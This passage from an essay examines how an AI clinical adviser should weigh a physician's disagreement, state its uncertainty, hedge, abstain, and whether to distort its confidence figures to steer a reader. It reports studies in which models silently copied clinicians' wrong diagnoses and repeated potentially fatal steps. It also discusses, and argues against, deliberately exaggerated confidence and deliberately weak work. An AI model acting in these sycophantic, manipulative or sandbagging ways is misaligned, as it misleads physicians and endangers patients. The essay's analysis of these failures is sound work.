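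The second premise is that the physician is accountable for the decision. She signs the order and may have to defend it before a court or a licensing board, which the AI will not. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which social accountability reduced automation bias, so an expert who expects to justify her decision may check the advice more carefully. Her accountability is a good reason to give her the last word, but it also gives her a strong reason to hear objections before she decides. Hearing them could also help prevent the bleed, which matters more to the patient than who is held responsible for it.

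There are practical as well as moral arguments for respecting professional autonomy. In earlier experiments that De-Arteaga and colleagues review, people knowingly gave up some accuracy to gain some control over an algorithm's output, and having this control made them less likely to abandon the algorithm after seeing it err. Physicians might therefore soon ignore an AI that tried to force its recommendation on them. One objection to deference is that professionals have this autonomy for the sake of the people they serve. A physician's freedom to choose between defensible treatments can hardly include a right not to hear about a risk that her patient would want her to consider.

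The AI can also be wrong, and its stated confidence may be least reliable for the unusual patients who most need careful judgement. But this is a reason to defer to the expert only if she is less likely to be wrong, which is no longer true on some tasks.

### The presumption that the expert knows better

In October 2026 Microsoft published a test of MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI agents question a simulated patient, order tests and debate the possible diagnoses. According to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), the system correctly diagnosed 83 percent of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while generalist physicians with reference materials correctly diagnosed 36 percent. On more typical emergency cases the scores were 80 and 47 percent.

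An earlier version of the test was easier to dismiss. Its 21 physicians scored 20 percent against the AI's 85.5 percent, but *AI vs doctors* (Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy, 2025) objected that they had worked without textbooks or colleagues. The new test addressed part of this objection by allowing references. A Chinese news report, *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (IT之家, 2026), points out that it still left out the specialists and teams who would normally take on such difficult cases.

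Like the written cases in most of the trials described above, these simulated cases leave out what only the expert knows, such as what a physician has learned from treating the patient for ten years or from seeing him wince when he sits up. Each case has an established answer, which many real patients never get. The task also ends with the diagnosis, so it doesn't test treatment decisions such as the choice of an anticoagulant dose, which depends partly on which harm the patient fears more. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) also reports that the simulation did not establish what would happen to patients, and that a hospital study is planned.

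On this evidence, an AI adviser shouldn't presume that a generalist interprets a difficult set of shared facts better than it does. A simulation in which both work from the same case file can't show how often the generalist has facts the adviser lacks.

### How far dissent should move the AI

Suppose the AI is 80 percent sure that the patient's kidneys are still failing, which means odds of 4 to 1. The physician signs the full dose despite its warning. Bayes' rule gives the confidence that the AI should have afterwards:

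new odds = old odds × (chance of dissent if the AI is right ÷ chance of dissent if the AI is wrong)

If the physician is three times as likely to dissent when the AI is wrong as when it is right, her dissent lowers the odds that the AI is right from 4:1 to 4:3, and the AI's confidence falls from 80 to 57 percent. For example, among 100 such warnings, the AI is right in 80 and wrong in 20. If the physician overrides 20 percent of the correct warnings and 60 percent of the wrong ones, she dissents 16 times when the AI is right and 12 times when it is wrong. The AI is therefore right in 16 of the 28 disputed cases, or 57 percent.

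Now suppose she overrides 30 percent of warnings whatever the state of the patient's kidneys. She overrides 24 correct warnings and 6 incorrect ones, so the AI is right in 24 of the 30 disputed cases. Its confidence should stay at 80 percent.

An AI that lowers its confidence when an informative expert disagrees should also raise it when she agrees. Suppose the AI gives 100 warnings, of which 80 are correct. The physician who overrides 20 percent of correct warnings and 60 percent of wrong ones will accept 64 correct warnings and 8 wrong ones, so her agreement should raise the AI's confidence in a warning from 80 to 89 percent. An AI that adjusted only for disagreement would be systematically underconfident.

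A ratio of three is probably generous for many experts. In Allegheny County, workers overrode 43 percent of the mistaken mandatory labels and 34 percent of all mandatory labels. Because the 34 percent includes the mistaken labels, the workers were somewhat more than 1.26 times as likely to override a wrong label as a right one. At 1.26, an override would lower the AI's confidence only from 80 to 76 percent. Some of these overrides may not have been about risk. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that a worker can trust a score and still decide against an investigation, for example because of limited resources or a recent visit to the family.

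The Microsoft figures give a similar result under the simplifying assumptions that the physicians' errors were unrelated to the AI's and that the two never chose the same wrong diagnosis. A physician would then disagree with the AI in 64 percent of the cases it got right and all the cases it got wrong, so her disagreement should lower the AI's confidence from 83 to about 76 percent. The drop is small because a physician who is often wrong will often disagree with correct advice, which makes her disagreement weak evidence that the AI is wrong.

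The AI usually can't tell from a signature which ratio applies, but it can ask the physician for her reason. If she replies that these alerts always exaggerate, she would have overridden this one whether or not it was right, so the AI should stay at 80 percent. If she replies that this morning's kidney test was normal, the AI should use the test result itself, which may lower its confidence far below 57 percent. If her reason is that the patient fears a stroke above all else, his kidneys are no less likely to be failing, but the full dose may now be the right choice. If she cites a test that was already in the record, the AI shouldn't count it again, because it took that test into account in reaching 80 percent.

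Asking takes some of the physician's time, so it makes most sense when a lot depends on the answer. It also relies on the AI being able to judge the answer on its merits, and experiments with language models give some reason to doubt that it can.

### Agreement that the AI has copied

In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) tested how a clinician's opinion changes a model's advice. They took 61 case records that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published between January 2024 and January 2026, and cut each one off before the discussion of the diagnosis. They ran eight models in 21 configurations, which differed mainly in how much the model reasoned before answering. The models included GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which have all since been replaced by newer versions.

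Each model had to list possible diagnoses and recommend next steps under three conditions. In the first, the researchers gave it only the case. In the second, they added an expert clinician's list of diagnoses, which included the correct one, along with sensible next steps. In the third, the misleading condition, they removed the correct diagnosis from the list and replaced the next steps with ones that an inexperienced clinician might plausibly suggest, some of them dangerous. They instructed the model to analyse the case independently and not to mimic the clinician. They repeated each case 20 times per condition.

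With the expert's input, the share of runs in which the model listed the correct diagnosis rose by an average of 20.4 percentage points, with significant gains in all 21 configurations. With the misleading input, it fell by an average of 5.4 points, with significant drops in 14 configurations. GPT-4o's share fell by 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro's hardly changed. GPT-4o was the oldest OpenAI model in the test.

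The gain is harder to interpret than the loss. The expert's list contained the right answer, so a model could improve just by copying the list, and Lopez and colleagues could not separate copying from better reasoning. After the model saw the expert's next steps, the share of runs in which its own steps matched at least three of them rose from 20.3 to 53.8 percent.

The models also repeated dangerous suggestions. Of the misleading steps that clinicians had rated as potentially fatal, GPT-4o repeated 77.8 percent in at least one of its 20 runs, GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting repeated 25.9 percent, and Gemini 3 Pro at its highest setting repeated 11.1 percent.

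In a further experiment, the researchers had the model commit to one diagnosis and then argued against it. They argued for the correct diagnosis if the model was wrong, and for a plausible wrong one if it was right. An ideal adviser would change its mind only when it was wrong. GPT-4o gave way 100 percent of the time when it was wrong and 97 percent when it was right. GPT-5 with reasoning gave way about 27 percent of the time when it was wrong and 6 or 7 percent when it was right. It was much harder to mislead, but it also rejected most arguments for the correct diagnosis.

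Given these numbers, the expert can't treat such agreement as an independent check. Suppose a physician and a model disagree. One of them is right, and she thinks the odds are even. She argues her case, and the model then agrees with her. GPT-4o would have agreed almost as often had she been wrong, so its agreement should raise her confidence only from 50 to 51 percent. GPT-5 seldom gives in to a wrong argument, so its agreement should raise her confidence to about 80 percent. But she may not be able to tell the two cases apart from what she sees on the screen.

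The physician may not notice that the model has conceded anything. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, often shows up as flattery or a sudden change of mind. Lopez and colleagues were more concerned with a model that silently adopts the clinician's diagnosis and presents it as its own analysis. They found the same pattern with clinicians' real notes from the diagnostic trial by Everett and colleagues. GPT-4o's list shared at least three diagnoses with the clinician's in 8.3 percent of runs when it worked alone, and in 79.4 percent after it had seen the clinician's list.

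Hearing the reasons for a wrong diagnosis didn't reliably help the models reject it. When the researchers added supporting reasons to the wrong diagnosis, GPT-5 without extended reasoning gave up the correct one in 45.7 percent of runs, compared with 16.5 percent for the bare assertion. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed the opposite pattern, giving way in 42.9 percent of runs with reasons and 73.9 percent without. Because a wrong diagnosis can come with plausible reasons, an AI that asks a physician why she disagrees has to check her answer against the record.

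One simple remedy, which Lopez and colleagues advise for models that conform easily, is for clinicians to get the AI's opinion before entering their own. They also tried adding a sentence to the clinician's input admitting that she isn't confident in her reasoning. In the three models they tested, this recovered most or all of the accuracy lost to the misleading input and kept the benefit of expert input, but it did not reliably stop GPT-5 from repeating the most dangerous steps. It is also odd to require a confident physician to say that she is unsure. It would be better for the AI to record its estimate before it reads hers, and to show her that estimate and any later revision, with the reason for the change.

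### Whether a physician may decline to defer

If an AI is more accurate than physicians, a physician who overrides it might be negligent. Froomkin and colleagues predicted in 2019 that malpractice law would come to require the use of demonstrably superior machines in some areas of diagnosis. Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, argues that under English law a physician does not breach her duty merely by declining to defer to a more accurate system. Her article, in the *Medical Law Review*, concerns systems that find patterns in patient data and does not cover generative AI.

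English courts judge a doctor by what a responsible body of medical opinion accepts as proper, a test from the *Bolam* case of 1957. Since *Bolitho* in 1997, that opinion must also have a logical basis. Berz argues that accuracy figures alone cannot settle whether a doctor was reasonable under these tests to override an AI. A system that beats the average doctor may not beat a particular doctor on a given case. In the chest X-ray experiment, for example, about one radiologist in five was at least as good as the AI. High average accuracy can also hide poor results for patients who have rare conditions or belong to groups that are scarce in the training data.

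In Berz's view, a physician can have a duty to follow the AI only if the system has regulatory approval and suits the patient. It must also be endorsed by a body such as the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which issues clinical guidance in England, or be accepted by the profession as reliable. And the physician must be able to understand in clinical terms why it made the recommendation. Even then, she may depart from the recommendation, but a court would expect her to give clinical reasons. She may be negligent if she accepts an output that contradicts the other clinical evidence.

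The most debatable condition is that the physician must understand the recommendation. Physicians prescribe drugs without knowing exactly how they work, because trials have shown that the drugs are effective. Berz replies that approval of an AI system doesn't yet give the assurance that drug regulation gives. That is a good reason to demand better trials, but it is less clear that explanations can replace them, since explanations did little to help people catch wrong advice in the experiments described earlier. It would be hard to defend ignoring a system with an excellent record in patients like this one only because it could not explain its recommendation.

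Berz also wants clinicians to document how they accepted, modified or set aside the AI's output. English courts can draw inferences against a party that failed to keep records it had a duty to keep. An AI that drops its warning when the physician objects makes such a record less complete. But a written disagreement could later serve as evidence against the physician, and if she worries about that, she may follow advice she believes is wrong. Berz's position reduces this pressure, since a reasoned departure from the AI's advice would not count as negligence. A physician is still likely to feel the pressure if she doesn't know the law or doesn't trust a court to agree.

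When disagreements remain, Berz considers asking a second physician, discussing the matter with the patient, and automatically referring high-stakes cases to human review. She doubts that patients can judge between a doctor and a machine when they are not equipped to assess either, so the physician remains responsible for deciding in the patient's interests.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

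Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave. Its standards for good professional conduct include flagging a course of action that seems mistaken while respecting the final decision of the person Claude is working for. In the anticoagulant case, Claude would voice its disagreement and leave the order to the physician. The company also wants Claude to express neither more nor less confidence than it has, and to avoid needless caveats.

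Claude may decline all or part of a task, but it should then act as a "transparent conscientious objector", according to a passage quoted in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*. It need not give its reasons, but it must not do deliberately poor work while implying that this is its best. For example, if a physician asked for a note justifying the full dose, Claude could write it properly or decline openly, but it could not write a deliberately weak one.

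Anthropic is much more restrictive about action outside the conversation. For now it wants Claude to treat unauthorised whistleblowing as essentially ruled out, even in cases of severe misconduct, because it does not yet consider Claude's judgement good enough and mistakes could do great harm. Claude could still use routes that a hospital has authorised, such as a message to the pharmacist. The constitution is written for Anthropic's general-access models, and some of the company's specialised models don't fully fit it, so a hospital can't assume that every Anthropic product follows these norms. Anthropic also acknowledges in *Claude's new constitution* (2026), its announcement of 22 January, that even the general models may not always live up to them.

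OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec, whose current version dates from 29 October 2026. OpenAI explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address, "while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight". Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises the new version's values. Honesty includes being truthful about what the model is uncertain about, and support for human agency means strengthening people's ability to "understand, choose and act for themselves". An AI that hid its disagreement to spare the physician an argument would fall short of both values, and so would one that tried to take the decision away from her. As part of care, OpenAI also wants models to attend to the circumstances of the people affected, who here would include the patient.

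These general principles don't settle how much a model should change its position when a physician disagrees with it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new examples have answers too obvious to teach a model what to do in difficult cases. One such case is when a qualified physician overrides a well-founded warning without giving a reason.

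## Stating uncertainty without empty hedging

An AI that disagrees with a physician but lets her decide on the order still has to tell her how sure it is. Advisers often do this by hedging, using words such as "may", "possibly" or "cannot be excluded" to seem less committed to a claim. An adviser can use the same words to warn the reader that the claim has a real chance of being wrong, or merely to avoid blame if it is.

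Hedging is informative only to the extent that the adviser hedges more often when it is wrong. Suppose an adviser is right in 80 of 100 cases, and hedges 85 percent of its right answers and 95 percent of its wrong ones. It then hedges 68 right answers and 19 wrong ones, so a hedged answer is right 78 percent of the time. A reader who knows the adviser's record already expected 80 percent, so she learns almost nothing from the hedge. Suppose another adviser is equally accurate but hedges only 10 percent of its right answers and 60 percent of its wrong ones, or 8 right answers and 12 wrong ones. Its hedged answers are right 40 percent of the time and its plain answers 90 percent, so the reader knows which ones to check.

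How informative a hedge is depends on the ratio of the two rates, as with a physician's dissent. That ratio is about 1.1 in the first example (95 ÷ 85) and 6 in the second (60 ÷ 10). The heavy hedger's plain answers do carry some information, since 12 of the 13 are right. But it gives only 13 plain answers in every 100, and the reader would have to notice that a familiar phrase was missing.

This test requires a record of many answers and what happened afterwards, so it can't be run on a single message. Hospitals have such records for some of their human advisers.

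### Hedging in radiology reports

In *The rules of actionable reporting*, McCoubrie (2026) says hedging has been a problem in radiology for over a century. He distinguishes it from expressing uncertainty properly, and doesn't think defensive hedging protects a radiologist from liability. *Improved Diagnostic Confidence Imparted by Radiologists in Radiology Reports After Educational Interventions* lists several motives for hedging, including real doubt about the diagnosis, fear of legal trouble and a wish to soften the findings. The last two have little to do with how likely the radiologist is to be wrong, so hedges written for those reasons will tend to be empty.

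In *Indeterminate CT reporting of adult acute appendicitis*, Siriphiphatcharoen, Kaewlai and colleagues (2026) grouped 983 CT reports on suspected appendicitis by the wording of their conclusions and checked each patient's final diagnosis. Thirty-nine radiologists at a large teaching hospital had written the reports. Appendicitis was present in 0.8 percent of patients with a negative report, 35.5 percent of those with a hedged report, and 95.2 percent of those with a positive report.

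These radiologists hedged mostly when the diagnosis was uncertain, and their unhedged conclusions were wrong in only 21 of 831 cases. But a hedged report still gave the surgeon little help. Her best estimate of the chance of appendicitis after reading one was about the same as before the scan, roughly the 40 percent rate among all the patients.

Two more radiologists reread the 152 hedged reports, without the images, to judge how certain whoever wrote each one had been. They decided that 33 of the reports meant "negative", with a chance of appendicitis below 10 percent. The published counts imply that one of those 33 patients had appendicitis, compared with 53 of the other 119. So a phrase like "acute appendicitis cannot be excluded" could have meant a risk of 3 percent or of 45 percent. The two radiologists could often tell which from the rest of the report, but a surgeon may be less practised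 at interpreting how radiologists write.

Siriphiphatcharoen and colleagues also tried replacing the radiologists' wording with a fixed rule based on the width of the appendix and signs of inflammation. One version of the rule left 28 percent of patients in the uncertain middle group, nearly twice as many as the radiologists had. But it split that group into "possible", where 19 percent had appendicitis, and "probable", where 76 percent did. An adviser can therefore hedge often and still be informative, as long as its hedges distinguish between levels of likelihood.

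### Three versions of the anticoagulant advice

Users can reasonably object to an AI's empty hedges and ask instead for a recommendation, the probability that it is right, and the fact that would change it. But they can't reasonably ask the AI to hide its doubt, because a physician ordering a full dose of anticoagulant, for example, would then decide with a false idea of the risk.

An AI that hedges to protect itself might write: "Anticoagulants may increase the risk of bleeding in patients with reduced kidney function. Please consider the clinical context." This warning applies to every such patient, and the AI would give it whether the dose was right or wrong, so it doesn't help the expert judge the dose.

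An AI that hides its doubt might write, "The full dose is unsafe for this patient. Reduce it." This is clear, but the physician can't tell from it that 88 of 100 such patients would have no serious bleed on the full dose, or that the AI can't know about a clot that nobody entered in the record.

A better message would be: "I recommend the reduced dose. Among 100 patients with records like this one, I would expect about 12 serious bleeds on the full dose and 3 on the reduced dose. This relies on a kidney test from three weeks ago and on the record showing no earlier clot. A normal test since then, or a clot I don't know about, could make the full dose the better choice."

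The 12 percent in this message is a risk to the patient, not a hedge on the recommendation. The AI can be quite sure that the reduced dose is better for patients with this record and still expect most of them to avoid a bleed on either dose.

The figure is also an average over something the AI doesn't know. Suppose the AI is 80 percent sure that the kidneys are still failing. It expects 14 bleeds per hundred patients on the full dose if they are and 4 if they have recovered, so its overall estimate is 0.8 × 14 + 0.2 × 4 = 12. For a physician who saw a normal result this morning, the right figure is 4. She will know to distrust the 12 only if the AI tells her that it depends on the old test, so a calibrated number without that detail could still mislead her.

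A fact probably belongs in such a message only if it has a fair chance of being true and would change the dose. One reason to put the recommendation and its probability first is McCoubrie's point that the conclusion is the only part of a long radiology report that busy clinicians are sure to read.

One objection is that the AI gives the physician an excuse to keep her order, because she can cite an earlier clot. That may happen sometimes, but a pharmacist can check her claim by asking about the clot, which nobody can do with an appeal to "clinical context".

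### Words for probabilities

Many advisers would rather write "a serious risk of bleeding" than "12 percent", but people can take such a phrase to mean very different odds. In March 1951 an American intelligence estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". Kent, who sat on the board that approved the estimate, recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that a State Department official asked him what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The official was taken aback, because he and his staff had read it as much less likely. Kent then asked the other board members, who had all worked on the estimate and agreed to the wording, and found that they had meant odds ranging from 20 percent to 80 percent.

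Kent proposed a scale of five terms. "Almost certain" would mean 93 percent, give or take about 6, and "probable" would mean 75 percent, give or take about 12. He wanted analysts to reserve "possible", with no adjective, for events whose odds they could not estimate. Some colleagues, whom he called the poets, objected that this gave language a bogus precision. He conceded their best point, that many readers are poets too and will miss a carefully chosen term.

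A scale of this kind works only if the reader shares it. Wark, in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, reports a survey that found general agreement on "probable" and some of its equivalents, but much disagreement about other terms. Even "probable" is used inconsistently. Kent listed "likely" as a synonym for it, but the researchers in the appendicitis study counted "likely" as a positive report and "probable" as an indeterminate one.

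The largest study of such terms tested the wording of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. Budescu and his colleagues showed eight sentences from the panel's reports to members of the public in 17 languages and collected almost 11,000 valid responses (Budescu, 2016, *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*). The panel defines "very likely" as above 90 percent and "unlikely" as below 33 percent. In all 25 samples, readers took the terms to mean probabilities much closer to 50 percent than the panel intended.

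Some participants could consult the panel's table of definitions, while others saw the range in the sentence, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". The second group's readings were closer to the official meanings and varied less. According to Fordham University, where Budescu works, the added numbers doubled the rate of correct readings for the most extreme terms. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, written for the agency's experts, reports that access to the table alone reduced misreadings only slightly.

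Official scales also conflict. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) uses the US intelligence agencies' scale, on which "very unlikely" means 5 to 20 percent. The IPCC uses the same words for anything below 10 percent. A 15 percent risk of bleeding would be "very unlikely" on the intelligence scale but not on the IPCC's.

Most of this evidence comes from lay readers, including the evidence in *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, a review of 33 studies in which the average reading of "rare" ranged from 7 to 21 percent and that of "common" from 34 to 71 percent. Professionals share a vocabulary to some extent. In *Communication in radiology*, a study at a cancer centre, radiologists and the physicians who received their reports ranked terms by the certainty they express. The two groups' averages were often close, with "suggestive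 of" at 7.8 for the radiologists and 7.6 for the other physicians. But individuals varied widely, which matters because a patient's care depends on how one physician reads one report. Of the referring physicians, 86 percent favoured a standard vocabulary.

An AI can give a numerical range beside a word such as "likely", as Budescu recommends, and narrow the range only when its evidence allows. This avoids the usual objection to numbers, that they suggest more precision than the adviser has.

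### Base rates and natural frequencies

Physicians can also misread numbers, particularly when they have to combine an estimate with a base rate, which is how common a condition is before any test. *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks* (Hoffrage, Krauss and colleagues, 2015) discusses a well-known example. One percent of 40-year-old women in routine screening have breast cancer. A mammogram is positive in 80 percent of women with cancer and 9.6 percent of women without it. A physician has to estimate the chance that a woman with a positive mammogram has cancer.

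In an early study, a researcher gave this problem to 100 physicians, and 95 answered between 70 and 80 percent. The right answer is 7.8 percent. The physicians seem to have confused the chance of a positive test given cancer, which is 80 percent, with the chance of cancer given a positive test.

The problem is much easier when it is stated in natural frequencies, which are counts from a single group of people. Of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer, and 8 of those 10 test positive. Of the 990 women without cancer, 95 test positive. So 8 of the 103 women who test positive, or 7.8 percent, have cancer. The counts already include the base rate, so the physician only has to add and divide.

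Hoffrage and colleagues report that the share of 160 gynaecologists who answered correctly rose from 21 percent with probabilities to 87 percent with natural frequencies. In a similar problem about bowel cancer, 1 of 24 physicians came close to the right answer with probabilities, while 16 of 24 in another group found it with natural frequencies. Hoffrage and some of his co-authors developed this approach, but other researchers have reached a similar conclusion. *How well do health professionals interpret diagnostic information?* (Whiting, Davenport and colleagues, 2015) reviewed 24 studies of health professionals and students. The share who correctly estimated the chance of disease after a test ranged from 0 to 61 percent, and most errors after a positive result were overestimates. All five studies that compared formats found that answers were more accurate with natural frequencies.

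Clinicians may not know they have this problem. In one study that Whiting and colleagues cite, 13 of 50 general practitioners said they understood the standard measures of a test's accuracy, but only one could define any of them in an interview. Experience didn't reliably help. In another study, 29 percent of newly qualified doctors estimated the probability accurately, compared with 15 percent of more experienced ones.

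These were mostly textbook problems, which tested whether physicians could calculate a probability but not whether they then treated patients better. An AI can also do the calculation itself, so it should tell the physician that 8 in 100 women with this result have cancer, rather than tell her that the test detects 80 percent of cancers and leave her to work out the rest. Frequencies are still useful when the AI does the calculation, because they make clear which group the figure describes. A physician who reads "12 of 100 patients with this record" may ask whether her patient differs from the others, as the man with the unrecorded clot does.

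### What readers pick up from a model's answer

A language model often has usable information about its own reliability that doesn't appear in its answer. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how much of this information reaches the reader. They gave 301 US residents, recruited online, 40 questions each with answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 or GPT-4o, models now several generations old. Participants read the model's answer and explanation, then estimated the chance that the answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the probability the model had assigned to its answer, which participants never saw.

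The calibration gap is the difference between how well the model's confidence matches its accuracy and how well the reader's confidence in the model matches that accuracy. The discrimination gap is the difference between how well the model's confidence and the reader's separate right answers from wrong ones. An adviser that is right 80 percent of the time and says "80 percent" after every answer is perfectly calibrated, but the stated figure is as empty as a hedge attached to every answer because it doesn't help the reader tell which answers are wrong.

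AUC measures discrimination as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1. The adviser that hedged nearly everything scores 0.55, and the one that hedged mostly its wrong answers scores 0.75.

The models in the experiment scored between 0.75 and 0.78, and the people who read their explanations scored about 0.6. So the models had about as much information as the informative hedger, but readers learned little more from them than from the empty one. Readers also overestimated how often the models were right. Plain, assertive wording had the same defect here as constant hedging, because it sounded the same whether the answer was right or wrong.

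In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues had the models write that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", and varied the length of the explanation. Readers trusted answers more when the models expressed more certainty. They also trusted longer explanations more, although the extra length didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Professionals may react differently to length. McCoubrie cites evidence that referring clinicians regard long, complex radiology reports as less reliable, perhaps because they suspect evasion.

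When the researchers then kept only the cases in which the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, both gaps narrowed substantially. This simulation reused existing responses, so no participant had used a system that always matched its wording to its confidence. The result is still good evidence that a few accurate words about uncertainty can convey much of the model's internal confidence.

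But showing readers the AI's uncertainty through matched wording did not by itself make their final answers more accurate. Participants saw the model's answer to each multiple-choice question before giving their own. Steyvers and colleagues attribute the result to participants' lack of independent knowledge. When participants rejected the model's answer, they were right 33 percent of the time, while the model was right on 39 percent of the same questions. Readers without that knowledge can recognize that an answer is doubtful and still not know a better one.

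When the adviser expresses doubt, a physician can usually repeat the kidney test or ask the patient about earlier clots, so the same doubt should be more useful to her than to a lay reader. These experiments used lay readers, so they couldn't test that. There are also proofs that even perfectly calibrated confidence is sometimes not enough for a reader to decide well.

In two recent studies, showing professionals uncertainty changed how they felt but had no demonstrated effect on their decisions. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), experts in nurse scheduling were less confident in their decisions when they saw a forecast with its uncertainty than when they saw the forecast alone. Adding the forecast's past performance did not significantly restore their confidence. But their confidence was not significantly related to how well they did the task, so there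 is no sign that losing confidence helped them, and it may not have harmed them either.

*Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis* found an effect in the other direction. Nine physicians made 270 assessments of software that outlines diseased tissue on spinal scans. When they had a map of where the software was uncertain, their average trust in the software rose from 3.2 to 3.8 on a five-point scale, and their review time fell from 45 to 39 seconds per case. They may have used the map to find the places that needed checking, or they may have felt reassured and checked less. Higher trust is an improvement only if it is concentrated on the correct outlines, which an average score can't show.

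### Declining to advise

A radiologist in the interview study *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* complained that "the software will never say that it doesn't know". Declining to advise is the most extreme form of hedging. Like other hedges, it is informative if the AI does it more often when its advice would have been wrong. The advice it does give then becomes more reliable.

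If the adviser that hedges 8 right answers and 12 wrong ones out of 100 withholds those 20, the accuracy of the answers it gives rises from 80 to 90 percent. But the physician loses 20 leads, 40 percent of which were right. For a diagnosis with a dozen candidates, a 40 percent lead may be the best one she has, and the AI should offer it and state the probability. If there are only two doses to choose from and the AI thinks its recommendation has a 40 percent chance of being right, it should recommend the other dose.

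Abstaining also affects how people treat the advice that follows. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, October 2026) reports an experiment with 455 online participants who made eight personal finance decisions. Each decision had two good options and several poor ones. Participants chose an option, saw the AI's message and could then change their choice. The AI advised one group every time, but for the other group it displayed "No advice available" on two of the middle four decisions. Both groups then received the same kind of advice on the last two decisions, and the researchers measured how often participants switched to the option the AI recommended.

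The effect depended on how highly participants rated their own expertise. Among the 30 percent who rated their financial skills highest, acceptance of the later advice was 38.2 percent if the AI had always advised and 53.3 percent if it had sometimes abstained. Among the others, it was 73.4 and 68.1 percent respectively. That drop was not significant on its own, but the two groups' reactions differed significantly. Participants' actual accuracy on the tasks did not predict the effect, so it seems to depend on whether people consider themselves experts.

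Abstaining sometimes appears to have prevented a decline in how often self-rated experts accepted the AI's advice. Wolczynski and colleagues examined decisions in which these experts had first chosen a poor option. Over the session, acceptance fell from 56.7 to 41.4 percent when the AI always advised, and rose from 60.6 to 67.2 percent when it sometimes abstained. This analysis used a small subsample, and the decline in the first group was only marginally significant. The researchers attribute the decline to the effort of judging each piece of advice, which people who trust their own judgement come to resent. Self-rated experts did report less mental effort when the AI sometimes abstained, but the researchers estimate that this accounted for only about 2.3 percentage points of extra acceptance.

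Participants had read that the AI would advise when its input was likely to help, but the experimenters chose at random when it would abstain. The abstentions therefore carried no information about the AI's reliability and were empty by the test for hedges, but they still made self-rated experts more receptive. This did no harm in the experiment because the AI's advice was always good. With an AI that is sometimes wrong, the same effect could lead experts to accept more bad advice along with the good, so developers shouldn't use abstention simply to make users more compliant. The participants were not credentialed professionals and the session lasted about 15 minutes, so a physician who uses a system every day may react differently.

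How the AI declines also matters in a hospital. If no message appears beside the anticoagulant order, the physician may assume that the AI checked the dose and found no problem, when it had no recent kidney test and made no estimate. The FDA counts such errors of omission as automation bias. The AI can avoid this mistake, and let the physician know which test to order, by writing "I can't estimate this patient's bleeding risk, because the record has no kidney test from the past year."

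## Changing the message to fit the reader

An AI can state its confidence accurately and clearly and still expect a particular physician to discount it. It could then send her a different message, chosen so that she ends up with the right belief or makes the right decision. The argument for doing this runs:

1. The adviser's aim is a good decision for the affected person.
2. The adviser can predict how the reader will misread the plain message.
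3. Some other message would lead her to a better decision.
4. So the adviser should send that other message.

The conclusion follows only if nothing else about the message matters, including whether it is true. The premises also have problems.

The term "good decision" is ambiguous. A physician who considers a clot twice as bad as a bleed may understand the AI's figures perfectly and still keep the full dose of anticoagulant. An adviser that kept changing its message until she cut the dose would be overruling her values, or her patient's, rather than correcting a misreading. It is safer for the adviser to aim for the decision she would make if she understood the advice correctly. Most experiments avoid this ambiguity by using tasks with a known right answer, such as whether a borrower repaid a loan.

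### What it takes to correct a discount

Suppose a physician will start a toxic drug only if she is at least 80 percent sure that the patient has an infection. She has no evidence of her own, so she considers infection as likely as not. The AI is calibrated and reports 90 percent, which is odds of nine to one. But she gives advice half its proper weight in log-odds, so she ends at odds of three to one, or 75 percent. That is below her threshold, so she doesn't start the drug.

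Halving the weight amounts to taking the square root of the odds, so for her to end at nine to one, the AI would have to report odds of 81 to one, or 98.8 percent. The same calculation gives the exaggeration needed at other levels of confidence:

| AI's real confidence | What she believes if the AI reports it honestly | What the AI must report for her to believe the real figure |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 55% | 69.2% |
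| 75% | 63% | 90.0% |
| 90% | 75% | 98.8% |
| 95% | 81% | 99.7% |
| 99% | 91% | 99.99% |

The figures in the last column cluster near 100. If the display rounds to the nearest ten, 95 and 99 percent both appear as 100, although the AI is wrong five times as often at 95 percent as at 99.

The exaggeration also works only on a reader who has exactly this habit and doesn't know about the correction. A colleague who takes 98.8 percent at face value will think the AI has about one chance in 80 of being wrong, when it has one in ten, and may skip a test that would have caught the error. If the physician learns the rule, she can convert 98.8 back to 90, give it half its proper weight as before, and end at 75 again. If she learns only that the system exaggerates, she may discount it more heavily. If she gives it a quarter of the proper weight, a reported 98.8 percent still leaves her at 75, and an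 honest 90 would leave her at 63.

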